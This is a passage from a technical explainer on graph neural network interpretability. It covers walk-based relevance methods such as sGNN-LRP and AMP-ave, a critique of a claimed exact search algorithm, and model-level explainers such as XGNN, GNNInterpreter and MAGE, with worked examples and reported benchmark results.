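Two later methods avoid going through all the walks. At the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2022, Xiong and colleagues presented a fast method for computing subgraph relevance, the total relevance of all walks inside a chosen group of nodes. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, by largely the same researchers, introduced a search for the strongest walks at ICML 2023. Both papers appeared on the arXiv preprint server only in May 2026, so they are older than their arXiv dates suggest.

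### How the number of walks grows

Each extra layer adds one step to every walk, and in that step the walk can move to any neighbour of its current node or stay where it is. In the three-node network 1–2–3, a walk has two possible next steps from node 1 or node 3 and three from node 2. One layer gives 7 walks, two layers give 17, three give 41 and seven give 1,393. The number grows by a factor of about 2.4 per layer.

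Denser graphs have a larger factor. If all n nodes can exchange information directly, a network with L layers has nᴸ⁺¹ walks, which is 390,625 for five nodes and seven layers. A five-node "house" with only six edges still has 30,057 walks at that depth.

### Scoring one walk with a masked forward pass

Schnake and colleagues rewrite each layer so that automatic differentiation, the routine that deep-learning software uses to compute gradients, returns a walk's relevance. In a GCN, three lines replace the combine step:

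P = Z W′

Q = P ⊙ const(ReLU(Z W) / P)

H = Q ⊙ M + const(Q) ⊙ (1 − M)

Z holds the features that each node has collected, W the trained weights, and W′ the weights adjusted by the gamma rule. The software treats anything inside const( ) as a fixed number when it differentiates. M is a mask that is 1 for the neurons of the node the walk visits in this layer and 0 for all others.

The second line turns the derivatives into LRP factors without changing the activations, and the third sets these factors to 0 for every node not on the walk. The software then differentiates the output with respect to the initial features of the walk's first node. Multiplying each resulting derivative by its feature and summing the products gives the walk's relevance.

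For the walk 2–3–3 in the three-node network, the masks select node 3 in both layers. The output is still 6 + 8 + 5 = 19, but the software now treats the 6 and the 8 as constants. The 5 is node 2's value after layer 1, also treated as a constant, plus node 3's value after layer 1, which is the sum of the initial values of nodes 2 and 3. The derivative of the output with respect to node 2's initial value is therefore 1. Multiplying this by the initial value, 2, gives the walk a relevance of 2.

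The same pass gives a derivative of 1 for node 3, but that node's initial value is 0, so the relevance of the walk 3–3–3 is zero. One pass can cover all walks that differ only in their first node, but the number of passes still grows exponentially with depth.

To reduce the work, Schnake and colleagues suggested scoring walks between large groups of nodes first and splitting up only the strongest. They also suggested abandoning a partial walk once its relevance falls below a threshold, although this can miss strong walks of opposite sign that cancel in the partial sum. For the image classifier VGG-16, they kept only the masks at the start and end of each block of layers. Because information travels a limited distance within a block, they could also follow many well-separated walks at once, covering a whole block in 49 backward passes.

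### The relevance of a subgraph in one pass

Xiong and colleagues found a more general shortcut for subgraph relevance. It relies on the fact that a walk's relevance is a product with one factor per layer. In a two-layer network, take a route from neuron i at the input through neuron j to neuron k in the last layer. Its relevance is

R(i, j, k) = s₁(i, j) · s₂(j, k) · r(k)

where r(k) is the relevance of k, s₂(j, k) is the share of it that LRP passes down to j, and s₁(i, j) is the share that j passes on to i. Each share depends only on the two neurons it connects, and not on the rest of the route.

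The probability of a path in a Markov chain has the same form. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next step depends only on the current position. If a particle started in the last layer and jumped down one layer at a time, with the LRP shares as its jump probabilities, subgraph relevance would correspond to the probability that the particle never left the chosen nodes. Unlike probabilities, shares can be negative, but the calculation still works because it only rearranges a sum.

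The direct way to get the subgraph relevance is to compute R(i, j, k) for every permitted route and add up the results. But s₁(i, j) doesn't depend on k, so the sum over k can move inward:

Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ s₁(i, j) s₂(j, k) r(k) = Σᵢ Σⱼ s₁(i, j) · [Σₖ s₂(j, k) r(k)]

The expression in brackets is a single number for each j. The right-hand side computes it once and reuses it for every i, while the left-hand side recomputes its terms for every route. The same step applies at each layer of a deeper network. This procedure is the sum-product algorithm, a standard tool for Markov chains and related models. The resulting method, sGNN-LRP (the s stands for "subgraph"), requires computation proportional to L × |S|² for a subgraph of |S| nodes, compared with about |S|ᴸ for scoring the walks one by one.

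In practice, sGNN-LRP is an ordinary LRP backward pass that discards any relevance arriving at a node outside the subgraph. For nodes 1 and 2 of the three-node network, it goes as follows:

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Discarded at node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| After layer 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Input | 4 | 8 | 0 |

The pass starts with the final values of nodes 1, 2 and 3, which are 6, 8 and 5, and discards node 3's 5. Node 1's final value was 3 + 3, from nodes 1 and 2, and node 2's was 3 + 3 + 2, from all three nodes. Nodes 1 and 2 therefore receive 3 + 3 = 6 each, and the pass discards the 2 that goes to node 3. One layer down, nodes 1 and 2 both had the value 3, of which node 1 had supplied 1, node 2 had supplied 2 and node 3 had supplied nothing. Each 6 therefore splits into 2 for node 1 and 4 for node 2, which gives node 1 a total of 2 + 2 = 4 and node 2 a total of 4 +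 4 = 8. Together they have 12, the same as the sum over the eight separate walks, and the discarded relevance is 5 + 2 + 0 = 7.

The code for the masked forward pass also stays the same, except that the mask in every layer now has a 1 for each node of the subgraph.

Subtracting subgraph relevances also isolates joint effects. Node 1 alone has a relevance of 1 (the walk 1–1–1) and node 2 alone has a relevance of 2 (the walk 2–2–2). Subtracting both from the pair's total of 12 leaves 9, the relevance of the walks that visit both nodes and no others. Xiong and colleagues used a three-way version of this subtraction to separate what carbon, nitrogen and oxygen atoms contribute together from what they contribute singly or in pairs.

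They timed both approaches on subgraphs of five nodes, using an ordinary processor and 50 random graphs per dataset. The times are in milliseconds.

| Dataset | Target GNN | Walk by walk | sGNN-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motif | GIN, 3 layers | 224 | 4.22 |
| BA-2motif | GIN, 5 layers | 6,070 | 6.44 |
| BA-2motif | GIN, 7 layers | 142,000 | 9.81 |
| MUTAG | GIN, 3 layers | 4,230 | 28.90 |
| Mutagenicity | GIN, 3 layers | 4,280 | 26.68 |
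| Graph-SST2 (sentences) | GCN, 3 layers | 316,000 | 29.94 |

The walk-by-walk baseline is slower than it needs to be. On BA-2motif, its running time grows by factors of 27 and 23 when two layers are added. This is close to 5², the growth we would expect if the code ran through every possible sequence of the five nodes, whether or not edges connect them. If the five nodes form a house, only about one in thirteen of these sequences is a real walk in the seven-layer network. Skipping the others would still leave the baseline about a thousand times slower than sGNN-LRP.

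sGNN-LRP scores a subgraph that someone has already chosen. A 25-node graph has 53,130 subsets of five nodes, so finding the best one is a search problem of its own. Xiong and colleagues used a greedy search, which adds whichever node gives the highest subgraph relevance at each step. It needs 25 + 24 + 23 + 22 + 21 = 115 evaluations to choose five nodes, but it can miss a group whose members matter only in combination.

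### Counting walks that leave the subgraph

The original definition of subgraph relevance excludes any walk that leaves the subgraph, even once. Xiong and colleagues argue that a model should predict nearly the same from an important subgraph alone, and that its prediction should change sharply when that subgraph is removed. The original definition addresses only the first of these conditions.

Their generalised version has a discount parameter α between 0 and 1. It includes every walk that visits the subgraph at least once, and multiplies the walk's relevance by α for each stage, including the input, at which the walk is outside the subgraph.

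For nodes 1 and 2 of the three-node network, the walks that stay inside contribute 12. The walks 1–2–3, 2–2–3 and 2–3–2 each spend one stage at node 3 and have a total relevance of 5. The walk 2–3–3 spends two stages there and has a relevance of 2. With α = 0.5, the result is

12 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 2 = 15

With α = 0, the result is the original 12. With α = 1, it is the relevance of the whole graph minus that of the walks that never touch the subgraph, here 19 − 0 = 19. This difference is LRP's estimate of how much the prediction would drop without the subgraph's nodes.

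To compute this, the user replaces the zeros in the mask with α. The user then runs a second pass to calculate the contribution of walks entirely outside the subgraph, and subtracts it.

The best value of α depends on the purpose. On BA-2motif, where the nodes outside the motif are random, values near 0 worked best for finding the motif. On MUTAG and the sentence data, a larger α sometimes gave better node rankings, and the best value differed between tests and between classes. Xiong and colleagues left a procedure for choosing α to future work.

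### The strongest routes between neurons

*Relevant Walk Search* finds strong walks quickly by replacing the sums in sGNN-LRP with maxima. It begins with routes between individual neurons. Working down from the last layer, the algorithm stores the best route from each neuron to the output. For each neuron in the layer below, it compares only these stored routes, each multiplied by the share that connects the neuron to it.

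This works because multiplying two values by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger. A negative number would reverse the order, so the search uses absolute values and picks out the positive routes afterwards.

The second-strongest route must differ from the strongest one at some layer. For each layer, the algorithm finds the best route that first differs from the strongest one at that layer, counting from the input. The best of these candidates is the second-strongest route. Repeating the procedure gives as many routes as the user wants, and most of the stored values can be reused.

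This neuron-level search is exact. On BA-2motif, it found the 100 strongest routes in 3.4 seconds, while an exhaustive search took over three hours. But the list was repetitive. In one graph, all 100 routes ran through neuron 9 in the first layer and neuron 11 in the second, and the first 54 had nearly the same relevance. Users usually want to know which atoms or words a prediction depended on, so they need walks between nodes.

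### Why the search is harder for nodes

The relevance of a walk between nodes is the sum over all the neuron routes inside it. The search therefore has to find the nodes that maximise a sum over neurons. The maximum and the sum cannot be swapped, because the best upper half of a walk can depend on the neurons that the lower half uses.

Suppose node K has two neurons, and a walk can continue from K towards the output through either node A or node B. These routes bring different amounts of relevance down to K:

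| Route above K | Neuron 1 of K | Neuron 2 of K | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| through A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| through B | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The route through A has the larger sum. But if a lower node J supplies all of neuron 1 and none of neuron 2, the walk J–K–A has a relevance of 2 and J–K–B has 3. An algorithm that has kept only the route through A can no longer find J–K–B, the more relevant walk. Keeping every route that might still lead to the most relevant walk can make the number of routes grow exponentially again.

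AMP-ave ("approximate max-product search by averaging"), the node-level method in *Relevant Walk Search*, has this risk. At every node, it compares the routes above by their sums over the node's neurons and keeps the one with the largest sum. This gives the right answer if all the neurons of a node pass relevance down in similar proportions. AMP-ave also keeps the separate neuron values along the chosen route, so even if it picks the wrong walk, it scores that walk correctly.

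*Relevant Walk Search* reports these times, measured in seconds on a laptop processor. Infection is a simulated epidemic among 1,000 people, and its target GNN has four layers.

| Method | BA-2motif, 3 layers | Infection, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| AMP-ave, top walk | 0.003 | 0.137 |
| AMP-ave, top 25 walks | 0.123 | 1.217 |
| AMP-ave, top 1,000 walks | 2.574 | 86.006 |
| GNNExplainer (scores edges) | 0.371 | 60.621 |
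| GNN-LRP, all walks | 15.879 | over 10¹¹ |

Finding the top walk on BA-2motif thus took 0.003 seconds instead of 15.9. AMP-ave also uses much less memory than a direct implementation, because it can compute the shares from the activations and weights as needed. For one layer of a GIN on the infection data, this reduces the number of stored values from about a billion to about a million.

To measure accuracy, *Relevant Walk Search* compares AMP-ave with exhaustive searches on ten graphs from each of four datasets. AMP-ave found most of the true top walks when γ was at least 0.2, and also when γ fell from 3 in the first layer to 0 in the last. Its accuracy was low when γ was 0 in every layer, likely because the shares can then take very large positive and negative values, which makes the neurons of a node behave less alike.

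The paper plays this down because γ = 0 generally gives poor explanations and is rarely used. But γ = 0 is the only option for the chemistry model SchNet, so AMP-ave is least reliable for a kind of model where walks have been especially informative.

No theorem bounds AMP-ave's error at any γ. Users can request more walks than they need and sort them by score, which makes it less likely that a strong walk is missing. *Relevant Walk Search* also suggests grouping similar neurons and treating each group separately, but the computation required again grows exponentially with depth. AMP-ave returns only walks with positive relevance, so it doesn't show the evidence against a prediction.

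### A claimed exact algorithm

He and colleagues state in their 2025 paper on edge gradients that an exact node-level search is possible with a similar amount of computation. According to Theorem 5.2, one can find the most relevant walk between nodes in time proportional to L × (number of nodes + number of edges), multiplied by the time a matrix multiplication takes. They prove this by unrolling the GNN into layers, which gives a graph without loops, and then applying the standard longest-path algorithm for such graphs.

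The standard algorithm keeps only the best partial path for each node. This works if a path's value is a single number and extending two paths in the same way never changes which one ranks higher. A partial walk in a GNN has one number per neuron instead, and the ranking can change, as the example with A and B shows.

The published algorithm doesn't avoid this problem. He and colleagues write that they put off the sum over neurons until the final layer, but at every layer their pseudocode multiplies the accumulated gradient by the node's activations, sums over that node's neurons, and keeps only the route with the highest result. If K's two activations are both 1 and the gradients through A and B are (2, 2) and (3, 0), the scores are 4 and 3, so the algorithm keeps A and misses the better walk through B. In a network without biases, AMP-ave makes the same choice when γ = 0.

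The theorem therefore does not hold for all GNNs. The search is exact in special cases, such as when every node has a single neuron and no share is negative. The pseudocode also misprints "greater than" as "less than", so it would never store a walk if run as printed.

On their own version of the infection task, He and colleagues found that their algorithm recovered 99.07% of the true infection paths and AMP-ave recovered 91.12%, in about the same time. Since the two selection rules are so similar, the gap probably comes from how He and colleagues implemented AMP-ave, so it isn't evidence that their search is exact.

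The theorem's claim about speed does hold. *Relevant Walk Search* considers every pair of nodes in every layer, whereas He and colleagues follow only existing edges. The infection graphs in *Relevant Walk Search* have 1,000 nodes and about 4,000 directed edges. Including self-connections, that is about 5,000 connections to consider per layer instead of a million pairs. Following only existing edges can also speed up AMP-ave and the neuron-level search.

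The estimate of over 10¹¹ seconds for scoring all walks on the infection data makes sense only if it covers all 1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵ sequences of five nodes, including those that don't follow existing edges. Each person has about five incoming connections, including the self-connection, so only around 5⁴ = 625 real walks end at any one person. To explain the prediction for that person, one could score all of these walks and get the exact answer. The approximate search is more useful for denser graphs, deeper networks and predictions about a whole graph.

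## How XGNN generates a graph for each class

XGNN explains a class instead of a single prediction, by generating a small graph that scores highly for that class. It adapts a technique for explaining image classifiers.

### Input optimisation and why it fails on graphs

Input optimisation adjusts random pixels until an image classifier gives a chosen class a high score. Each step shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score:

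x ← x + η · ∂s_c / ∂x

Here x is the image, s_c is the score for class c, and η is a small step size. Each step changes the image and keeps the classifier's weights fixed, whereas ordinary training adjusts the weights.

Graphs are hard to optimize with gradients because edges are discrete, fractional edges have no meaning, and the graph must obey rules such as the maximum number of bonds per atom. Rounding a fractional edge to 0 or 1 after optimization can change the prediction, and a rule check that returns only yes or no has no gradient.

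XGNN avoids these obstacles by adding whole edges one at a time and checking the rules after each addition. *GNNInterpreter* (Wang and Shen, 2022) returned to gradient steps by adjusting the probability of each edge instead of the edge itself.

### Choosing an edge

XGNN generates graphs by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. The state is the graph built so far. It starts as a single node, which the user can pick at random or from knowledge of the field. For molecules, Yuan and colleagues usually started with a carbon atom, since organic compounds generally contain carbon.

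Each action adds one edge. The generator first selects a start node from the current graph, and then an end node. The end node can be another node in the graph, in which case the edge closes a cycle, or a new node from the candidate set, which holds one node of each available type. The candidate set for MUTAG has seven atoms, and the set for a graph with unlabelled nodes has one node. The generator can build a triangle from unlabelled nodes in three actions. It links the initial node to a new one, attaches a third node, and then joins the two nodes that are not yet linked.

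The policy, which determines the probability of each action, is itself a small GNN. It places the candidate nodes next to the current graph without connecting them, and runs three GCN layers over all the nodes together. This gives a table X̂ with 32 learned features per node. Two small networks turn the table into probabilities:

p_start = softmax(MLP₁(X̂))

p_end = softmax(MLP₂([X̂, x̂_start]))

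Softmax converts scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A mask excludes the candidate nodes from the first choice, since an edge must start in the existing graph, and another mask excludes the start node from the second choice. The second network receives the start node's features, x̂_start, as well as those of every node, because the best place to end an edge depends on where it starts. XGNN samples from these probabilities, so two runs can produce different graphs.

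### Rewarding the edge or undoing it

After each action, XGNN runs the target GNN on the new graph and computes a reward:

R = [p_c(G) − 1/ℓ] + λ₁ · (average of the same quantity over m rollouts) + λ₂ · R_rule

- p_c(G) is the probability that the target GNN gives to class c for the new graph G, and ℓ is the number of classes. Subtracting 1/ℓ makes the term positive only if the graph scores better than an even split between the classes.
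- A rollout continues from G with further actions until the graph is complete, and scores the result. Yuan and colleagues used ten rollouts per step. They are needed because an edge may pay off only later: two linked nodes contain no cycle, but they can be the start of one.
- R_rule is a negative number if the edge breaks a rule. Two rules always apply, which forbid double edges and graphs above a chosen number of nodes. The user can add others, such as the maximum number of bonds for each atom.
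- λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the user sets.

Suppose the target GNN has two classes and gives the new graph a probability of 0.9 for the class being explained. The first term of the reward is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the rollout term averages 0.3 and λ₁ is 1, the reward rises to 0.7. If the new edge also breaks a graph rule and the penalty is 1, the reward falls to −0.3. XGNN undoes any action with a negative reward, so it removes this edge and continues from the previous graph.

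The penalty needed to reject every forbidden edge grows with the number of classes. With two classes and λ₁ = 1, the first two terms always sum to less than 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so a penalty of 1 is enough. With five classes, their sum can approach 1.6, and the same penalty would fail to reject some forbidden edges. For molecules, Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the whole reward to −1 after any violation.

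The reward also trains the generator, through a method called policy gradient. For each action, the loss to minimise is

loss = R · [−log p_start(chosen node) − log p_end(chosen node)]

If the generator chose its two nodes with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, the bracket is 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.30. The loss is then 1.61 for a reward of 0.7 and −0.69 for a reward of −0.3. Training lowers the loss by making the same choices more likely in the first case and less likely in the second. The published formula has an extra minus sign in front of R, which is presumably a mistake, because with the usual definition of cross-entropy it would discourage good edges.

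The reward enters this formula as a plain number, so XGNN can work from predicted probabilities alone. The generator learns from a bad edge before XGNN removes it.

XGNN's training time grows with the cube of the number of edges in the generated graph. Wang and Shen point out that a graph of M edges takes M steps to generate, that each step needs rollouts of up to M further steps, and that each of those runs the target GNN on up to M edges. They measured 128 seconds per class on MUTAG, which is acceptable for graphs of a few atoms, but training would quickly become slow for larger graphs.

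### The test on cyclic and acyclic graphs

Yuan and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, Is_Acyclic, whose two classes differ in a known way, by whether a graph contains a cycle. The cyclic class contains grids, rings, wheels and circular ladders, and the acyclic class contains stars, paths and several kinds of tree. The graphs have 28 nodes and 30 edges on average, and the nodes carry no labels. The target GNN received each node's degree as its initial feature, applied two GCN layers, averaged the results over all nodes and classified the average. It reached an accuracy of 0.978 on the training graphs, but Yuan and colleagues did not report its accuracy on new ones.

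Yuan and colleagues ran XGNN for both classes with several limits on the number of nodes. Every graph generated for the cyclic class contained a cycle, and none generated for the acyclic class did. The target GNN gave nearly all of them a high probability. The lowest was 0.7544, for the cyclic class with a limit of three nodes. They note that no other three-node graph scores higher, but this is a weak check because only two connected three-node graphs exist, the path and the triangle. They concluded that the classifier very likely works by detecting cycles.

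The paper had no baseline. Yuan and colleagues explain that no other model-level method existed, and that methods for single predictions have a different purpose. They judged the generated graphs by eye. But a simple baseline was available for this dataset, because only 996 connected unlabelled graphs have seven nodes or fewer. A program could score all of them with the target GNN and find the highest score, which would show whether XGNN's search had succeeded. The number of possible graphs grows much faster with seven kinds of atom, so a learned search is easier to justify there.

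### Attempts to repeat the result

Wang and Shen trained their own GCN on Is_Acyclic to an accuracy of 1.0 and ran XGNN on it. Despite long tuning, XGNN never produced a graph with more than two nodes for either class. Its graphs for the cyclic class had a probability of 0.076 of being cyclic, below the average of 0.143 for random graphs. They also wanted to test the original target GNN, whose weights Yuan and colleagues had published, but the code that defined the model was missing. XGNN also gave no acceptable results on two other synthetic datasets from Wang and Shen.

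Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, had similar trouble using XGNN on IMDB-Binary, a dataset of film-actor networks labelled by genre. No graph generated for the "romance" class scored above 0.8, and XGNN never generated more than one node for "action".

The rule for undoing edges may explain part of this. Any cycle begins as a path, and a good classifier gives a path a low probability of being cyclic. If that probability is 0.076, the first term of the reward is −0.424, and XGNN keeps the edge only if the rollouts produce graphs with an average probability above 0.924. An untrained generator will rarely produce such graphs, so XGNN repeatedly deletes the edges that would begin a cycle. This doesn't explain the acyclic class, where small graphs already scored 0.927 and further edges should have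 earned positive rewards.

Both research groups were proposing competing methods, so they had less reason than XGNN's developers to make it work. Both also found that XGNN could generate high-scoring graphs for MUTAG. In *D4Explainer* (2023), another paper on a competing method, XGNN's graphs for Tree-Cycles reached average probabilities of 0.968 to 0.992. However, XGNN's success on Is_Acyclic seems to depend on details of the target GNN or the training settings that the original paper does not identify.

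Xuanyuan and colleagues object that XGNN explains one black box with another, since its generator is itself a neural network. This matters little when the generator finds a high-scoring graph, because anyone can run the target GNN on that graph and confirm its score without understanding the generator. But when it doesn't find one, the user can't tell whether no such graph exists or the generator missed it.

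### Does a high score show what the model relies on?

Even a successful search shows only that the target GNN gives a particular graph a high probability of belonging to the class. For Is_Acyclic, Yuan and colleagues went further and concluded that the model detects cycles, but other rules would favour the same graphs.

One such rule uses the average degree. A connected graph without cycles has one edge fewer than it has nodes, so its average degree is below 2. A connected graph with a cycle has at least as many edges as nodes, so its average degree is 2 or more. The target GNN received node degrees as input and averaged over nodes at the end, which makes this shortcut easy to learn. Another possible shortcut is to look for nodes with only one neighbour. Every tree has some, but rings, wheels, grids and circular ladders have none.

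With a limit of three nodes, all three rules favour the triangle over the path. A better test would use graphs on which the rules disagree. For example, a ring with a long tail contains a cycle but has a node with only one neighbour, and a triangle alongside several separate pairs of linked nodes contains a cycle but has an average degree below 2. If the model classified such graphs as acyclic, it would not be a cycle detector, even if XGNN had generated many rings for it.

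Wang and Shen ran a test of this kind with a graph from their own generator. Their target GNN recognised several motifs, including one called House-X, with 0.9964 accuracy. The generated graph for House-X did not match the true motif, so they looked for what the two had in common and guessed that the model used only the number of neighbours that nodes of each colour had. They then designed eight false motifs that fitted this guess and attached each to the same 5,000 graphs. The model classified between 55% and 88% of the resulting graphs as House-X. The generated graph gave them a hypothesis, but the evidence for it came from the experiment. Yuan and colleagues did no such experiment on Is_Acyclic.

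A high probability for a generated graph, even 0.99, is also weak evidence that the model has learned its task well. *PAGE* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2022) corrupted some of the labels to obtain GNNs of varying accuracy, then checked whether the more accurate models gave higher probabilities to XGNN's graphs. On three of six datasets the relationship was negative, with rank correlations of −0.40, −0.31 and −0.16. The highest correlation on the other three was 0.25.

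Users also have to decide which feature of a generated graph matters. Xuanyuan and colleagues argue that this invites bias, because two observers can read the same graph differently. Their analysis suggested that the IMDB model relied heavily on how many links each person had, which they could not have inferred from XGNN's graphs. In Is_Acyclic, people who expect cycles will notice them and not the average degree.

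### Classes with several causes

XGNN looks for the graph with the highest probability, but a class can have more than one cause. Suppose a model calls a molecule toxic if it contains either group A or group B, and gives the two cases probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98. A perfect search would always return a graph containing A, and the user would never learn about B. *Improving the quality of rule-based GNN explanations* (Kamal, Vincent and colleagues) calls it unrealistic to assume that a single graph can explain each class when the phenomenon is complex. *XInsight* (2023) makes the same objection and proposes generating a distribution of explanations.

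A user can generate more than one graph for a class with XGNN. Sampling gives some variety, and so does starting from different nodes, as Yuan and colleagues did with molecules. But training pushes every run towards the highest score, and the method doesn't check whether the graphs cover all the causes of a prediction.

XGNN's graph can also leave out part of the pattern that defines a class. On a dataset where the class depends on whether a five-node house is complete, Shin and colleagues found that XGNN's graph contained only three of the house's nodes. They count this as a failure of XGNN, but the graph could be correct if those three nodes are enough to make the model confident. Comparing the graph with the planted house can't distinguish between these two explanations.

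### Graphs unlike the training data

A classifier's probabilities are most reliable for inputs similar to its training data. XGNN never uses the training graphs when it generates its own, so its graphs can differ from them. Even the sensible graphs it generates for Is_Acyclic are far smaller than the training graphs.

Wang and Shen's generator normally looks for graphs that score highly and are also similar, in the target GNN's internal representation, to the average training graph of the class. When they switched off the similarity requirement for mutagenic molecules, the score rose significantly, but the nitro group that they regard as the true sign of the class disappeared. Such a graph shows that the model would misjudge a strange input, but it reveals little about why the model classifies real molecules as it does.

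*On GNN explainability with activation rules* (2024) tested whether the graphs XGNN generates occur in real molecules. It used XGNN to generate 40 graphs of at most six atoms for a model of mutagenicity, 20 for each class, and searched for them in the dataset. Only one was part of a real molecule. It was a carbon atom bonded to two carbons and a hydrogen, a fragment so common that it can hardly be a sign of mutagenicity. For the other 39, the largest piece shared with a real molecule covered 60% of the graph on average.

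XGNN addresses this with the rule term in its reward, but rules catch only the faults that someone has thought of. Some of the 40 graphs were non-planar, meaning they can't be drawn on paper without crossing bonds. Molecules with such graphs are rare. The smallest non-planar graph has five nodes, all linked to each other. If the nodes are carbon atoms, each has four bonds, so the graph passes the usual check on the number of bonds. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated molecules may not be real compounds, because they used only this simple rule.

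More rules would help, but Wang and Shen call writing them tedious, and add that in many fields no program can express what makes a graph realistic. *GCFX* (2026) likewise describes XGNN's reward as based on artificial graph rules. Each rule also removes graphs that the model might have scored highly, so strict rules make the output look more sensible whether or not the model is. A user auditing the model therefore has reason to look at graphs generated without the rules as well.

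### The starting node and the size limit

The user chooses both settings, and both affect the result. *D4Explainer* reports the average probability that a mutagenicity model assigned to the target class for 100 XGNN graphs at three size limits. With a limit of six atoms, the average was 0.523, hardly better than an even split between the two classes. It rose to 0.824 with seven atoms and 0.875 with eight.

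Wang and Shen noticed that their target GNNs became more confident when a graph contained more copies of the same pattern. A larger node limit can therefore let XGNN raise the score by repeating a pattern, which adds no information and makes the graph harder to read.

The starting node always stays in the graph, so it can also mislead users. Yuan and colleagues first linked chlorine with non-mutagenic molecules, then obtained a graph with chlorine that the model classified as mutagenic. They took the contradiction as a sign that the model has a weakness. It also shows that a conclusion drawn from one starting node may not hold for another, so users should try several before concluding anything.

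### Which models XGNN can explain

Yuan and colleagues tested XGNN only on models that classify whole graphs. They write in their survey that it is unknown whether the method would work for node classification. A node classifier makes each prediction for a single node, so the generator would have to build a neighbourhood around that node instead of a free-standing graph. *D4Explainer* applied XGNN to Tree-Cycles, a node-classification dataset, but compared only the probability and density of the generated graphs. *GnnXemplar* (2025) explains node classifiers with rules in ordinary language.

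Because the candidate set lists node types, it also limits each node to one feature with a fixed set of values, such as its element. Wang and Shen point out that XGNN can't generate continuous node features or edge features. It therefore can't be used to explain models that use distances between atoms or bond types.

Yuan and colleagues present XGNN as a general framework that can use any suitable graph generator. A better generator could remove the limits on features and make the search more reliable. However, a graph could still score highly without explaining the model, because the goal would still be to maximise the class probability.

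### The case for inspecting fewer explanations

Yuan and colleagues' main argument for XGNN is that it saves work, since a few generated graphs per class can replace many of the explanations of single predictions that people would otherwise have to read. The generated graphs are also easier to read than the data because they have only a handful of nodes, while the average Is_Acyclic graph has 28.

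Wang and Shen, though critical of XGNN, accept this argument and add another. Some models predict one class by default when they detect no evidence for the other. An explainer of single predictions must still highlight some part of the input, even though no part of it caused the prediction. A generated graph can expose the default, because a graph with no special pattern already gets a high score. Their Is_Acyclic model had such a default and gave random graphs an average probability of 0.857 of being acyclic.

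XGNN saves less effort if each generated graph needs follow-up experiments, repeated runs and a comparison with real data. The survey by Yuan and colleagues is more cautious than the original paper, noting that generated patterns may not exist in the real world. It describes explanations of single predictions as easier to understand because they refer to real inputs, and recommends using both kinds of explanation together. For example, XGNN might suggest that a model responds to rings, and GNN-LRP could then show whether walks around the ring account for the model's predictions on real molecules.

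## Later methods for explaining a whole model

XGNN's successors also explain a class instead of a single prediction, but most were designed to fix one particular weakness. GNNInterpreter, MAGE and a recent diffusion method are designed to generate more realistic graphs without hand-written rules. Of three other methods, one replaces the generated graph with logical rules, another with small changes that alter a prediction, and the third with a ranking of node features.

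### Learning a distribution over graphs

XGNN's users have to write down what a permissible graph looks like. GNNInterpreter, which Wang and Shen presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2023, takes this knowledge from the target GNN and its training data instead. It looks for a graph G that maximises

s_c(G) + μ · cos(h(G), h̄_c)

Here s_c(G) is the target GNN's score for class c before softmax, and h(G) is its embedding of the graph, the list of numbers it computes for the whole graph before classifying it. h̄_c is the average embedding of the training graphs in class c. The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction, so the second term rewards graphs whose embeddings are typical of the class. The user sets its weight, μ.

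GNNInterpreter gives every possible edge its own probability and adjusts these probabilities by gradient steps. Node types and edge types get probabilities in the same way. To run the target GNN, it draws a nearly discrete value for each edge:

edge value = σ((ω + log ε − log(1 − ε)) / τ)

ω is the adjustable log-odds of the edge, ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and τ is a temperature. Suppose ω is 0, an even chance, and ε is 0.7. With τ = 1 the edge value is 0.70, and with τ = 0.1 it is 0.9998. A low temperature therefore gives almost whole edges, while the formula still has a gradient with respect to ω. Further terms limit the number of edges and encourage the graph to hang together. At the end, the user draws ordinary graphs from the learned probabilities.

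On MUTAG, GNNInterpreter's graphs had an average target-class probability of 1.000 for both classes, compared with 0.986 (mutagenic) and 0.991 (non-mutagenic) for XGNN's. GNNInterpreter took 12 seconds per class, and XGNN took 128. GNNInterpreter's graph for the mutagenic class contained five nitro groups, whereas XGNN's contained one.

Unlike XGNN, this approach needs gradients, embeddings and training graphs, so it can't explain a model that users can only query. It also draws each edge independently, which makes it hard to represent alternatives, such as a class that requires exactly one of two edges. If each edge has a probability of 0.5, a quarter of the graphs will have both edges and another quarter will have neither.

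### Building molecules from motifs

XGNN's simple chemical rule, a limit on bonds per atom, did more to keep generated molecules valid than GNNInterpreter's similarity term, which is based on resemblance to an average embedding. *MAGE*, presented at ICLR in 2025, measured the share of generated molecules that were chemically valid. On Mutagenicity, it was 29.5% for XGNN and 16% for GNNInterpreter. On AIDS, a set of 2,000 compounds screened for activity against HIV, it was 81% and 8%. GNNInterpreter also tended to produce disconnected pieces.

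MAGE builds molecules from motifs, such as whole rings, that occur in real molecules. It takes the target GNN and a set of molecules as input and works in three steps.

1. It cuts each molecule at the bonds that connect its parts and collects the resulting fragments as motifs.
2. It learns a weight for each motif in each molecule. The weights add up to 1, and training adjusts them until the weighted sum of the motifs' embeddings leads the target GNN's classifier to the same prediction as the whole molecule. A motif's score for a class is its weight times the molecule's class probability, averaged over the molecules that contain it. If a motif has weight 0.8 in a molecule with probability 0.9, and 0.6 in one with probability 0.5, its score is (0.72 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.51. MAGE keeps the motifs above a threshold.
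3. It trains a generator to arrange these motifs in a tree and join them into a molecule. Training rewards both resemblance to real molecules of the class and a high class probability. When several ways of joining the motifs are possible, MAGE discards the chemically impossible ones and takes the one the target GNN scores highest.

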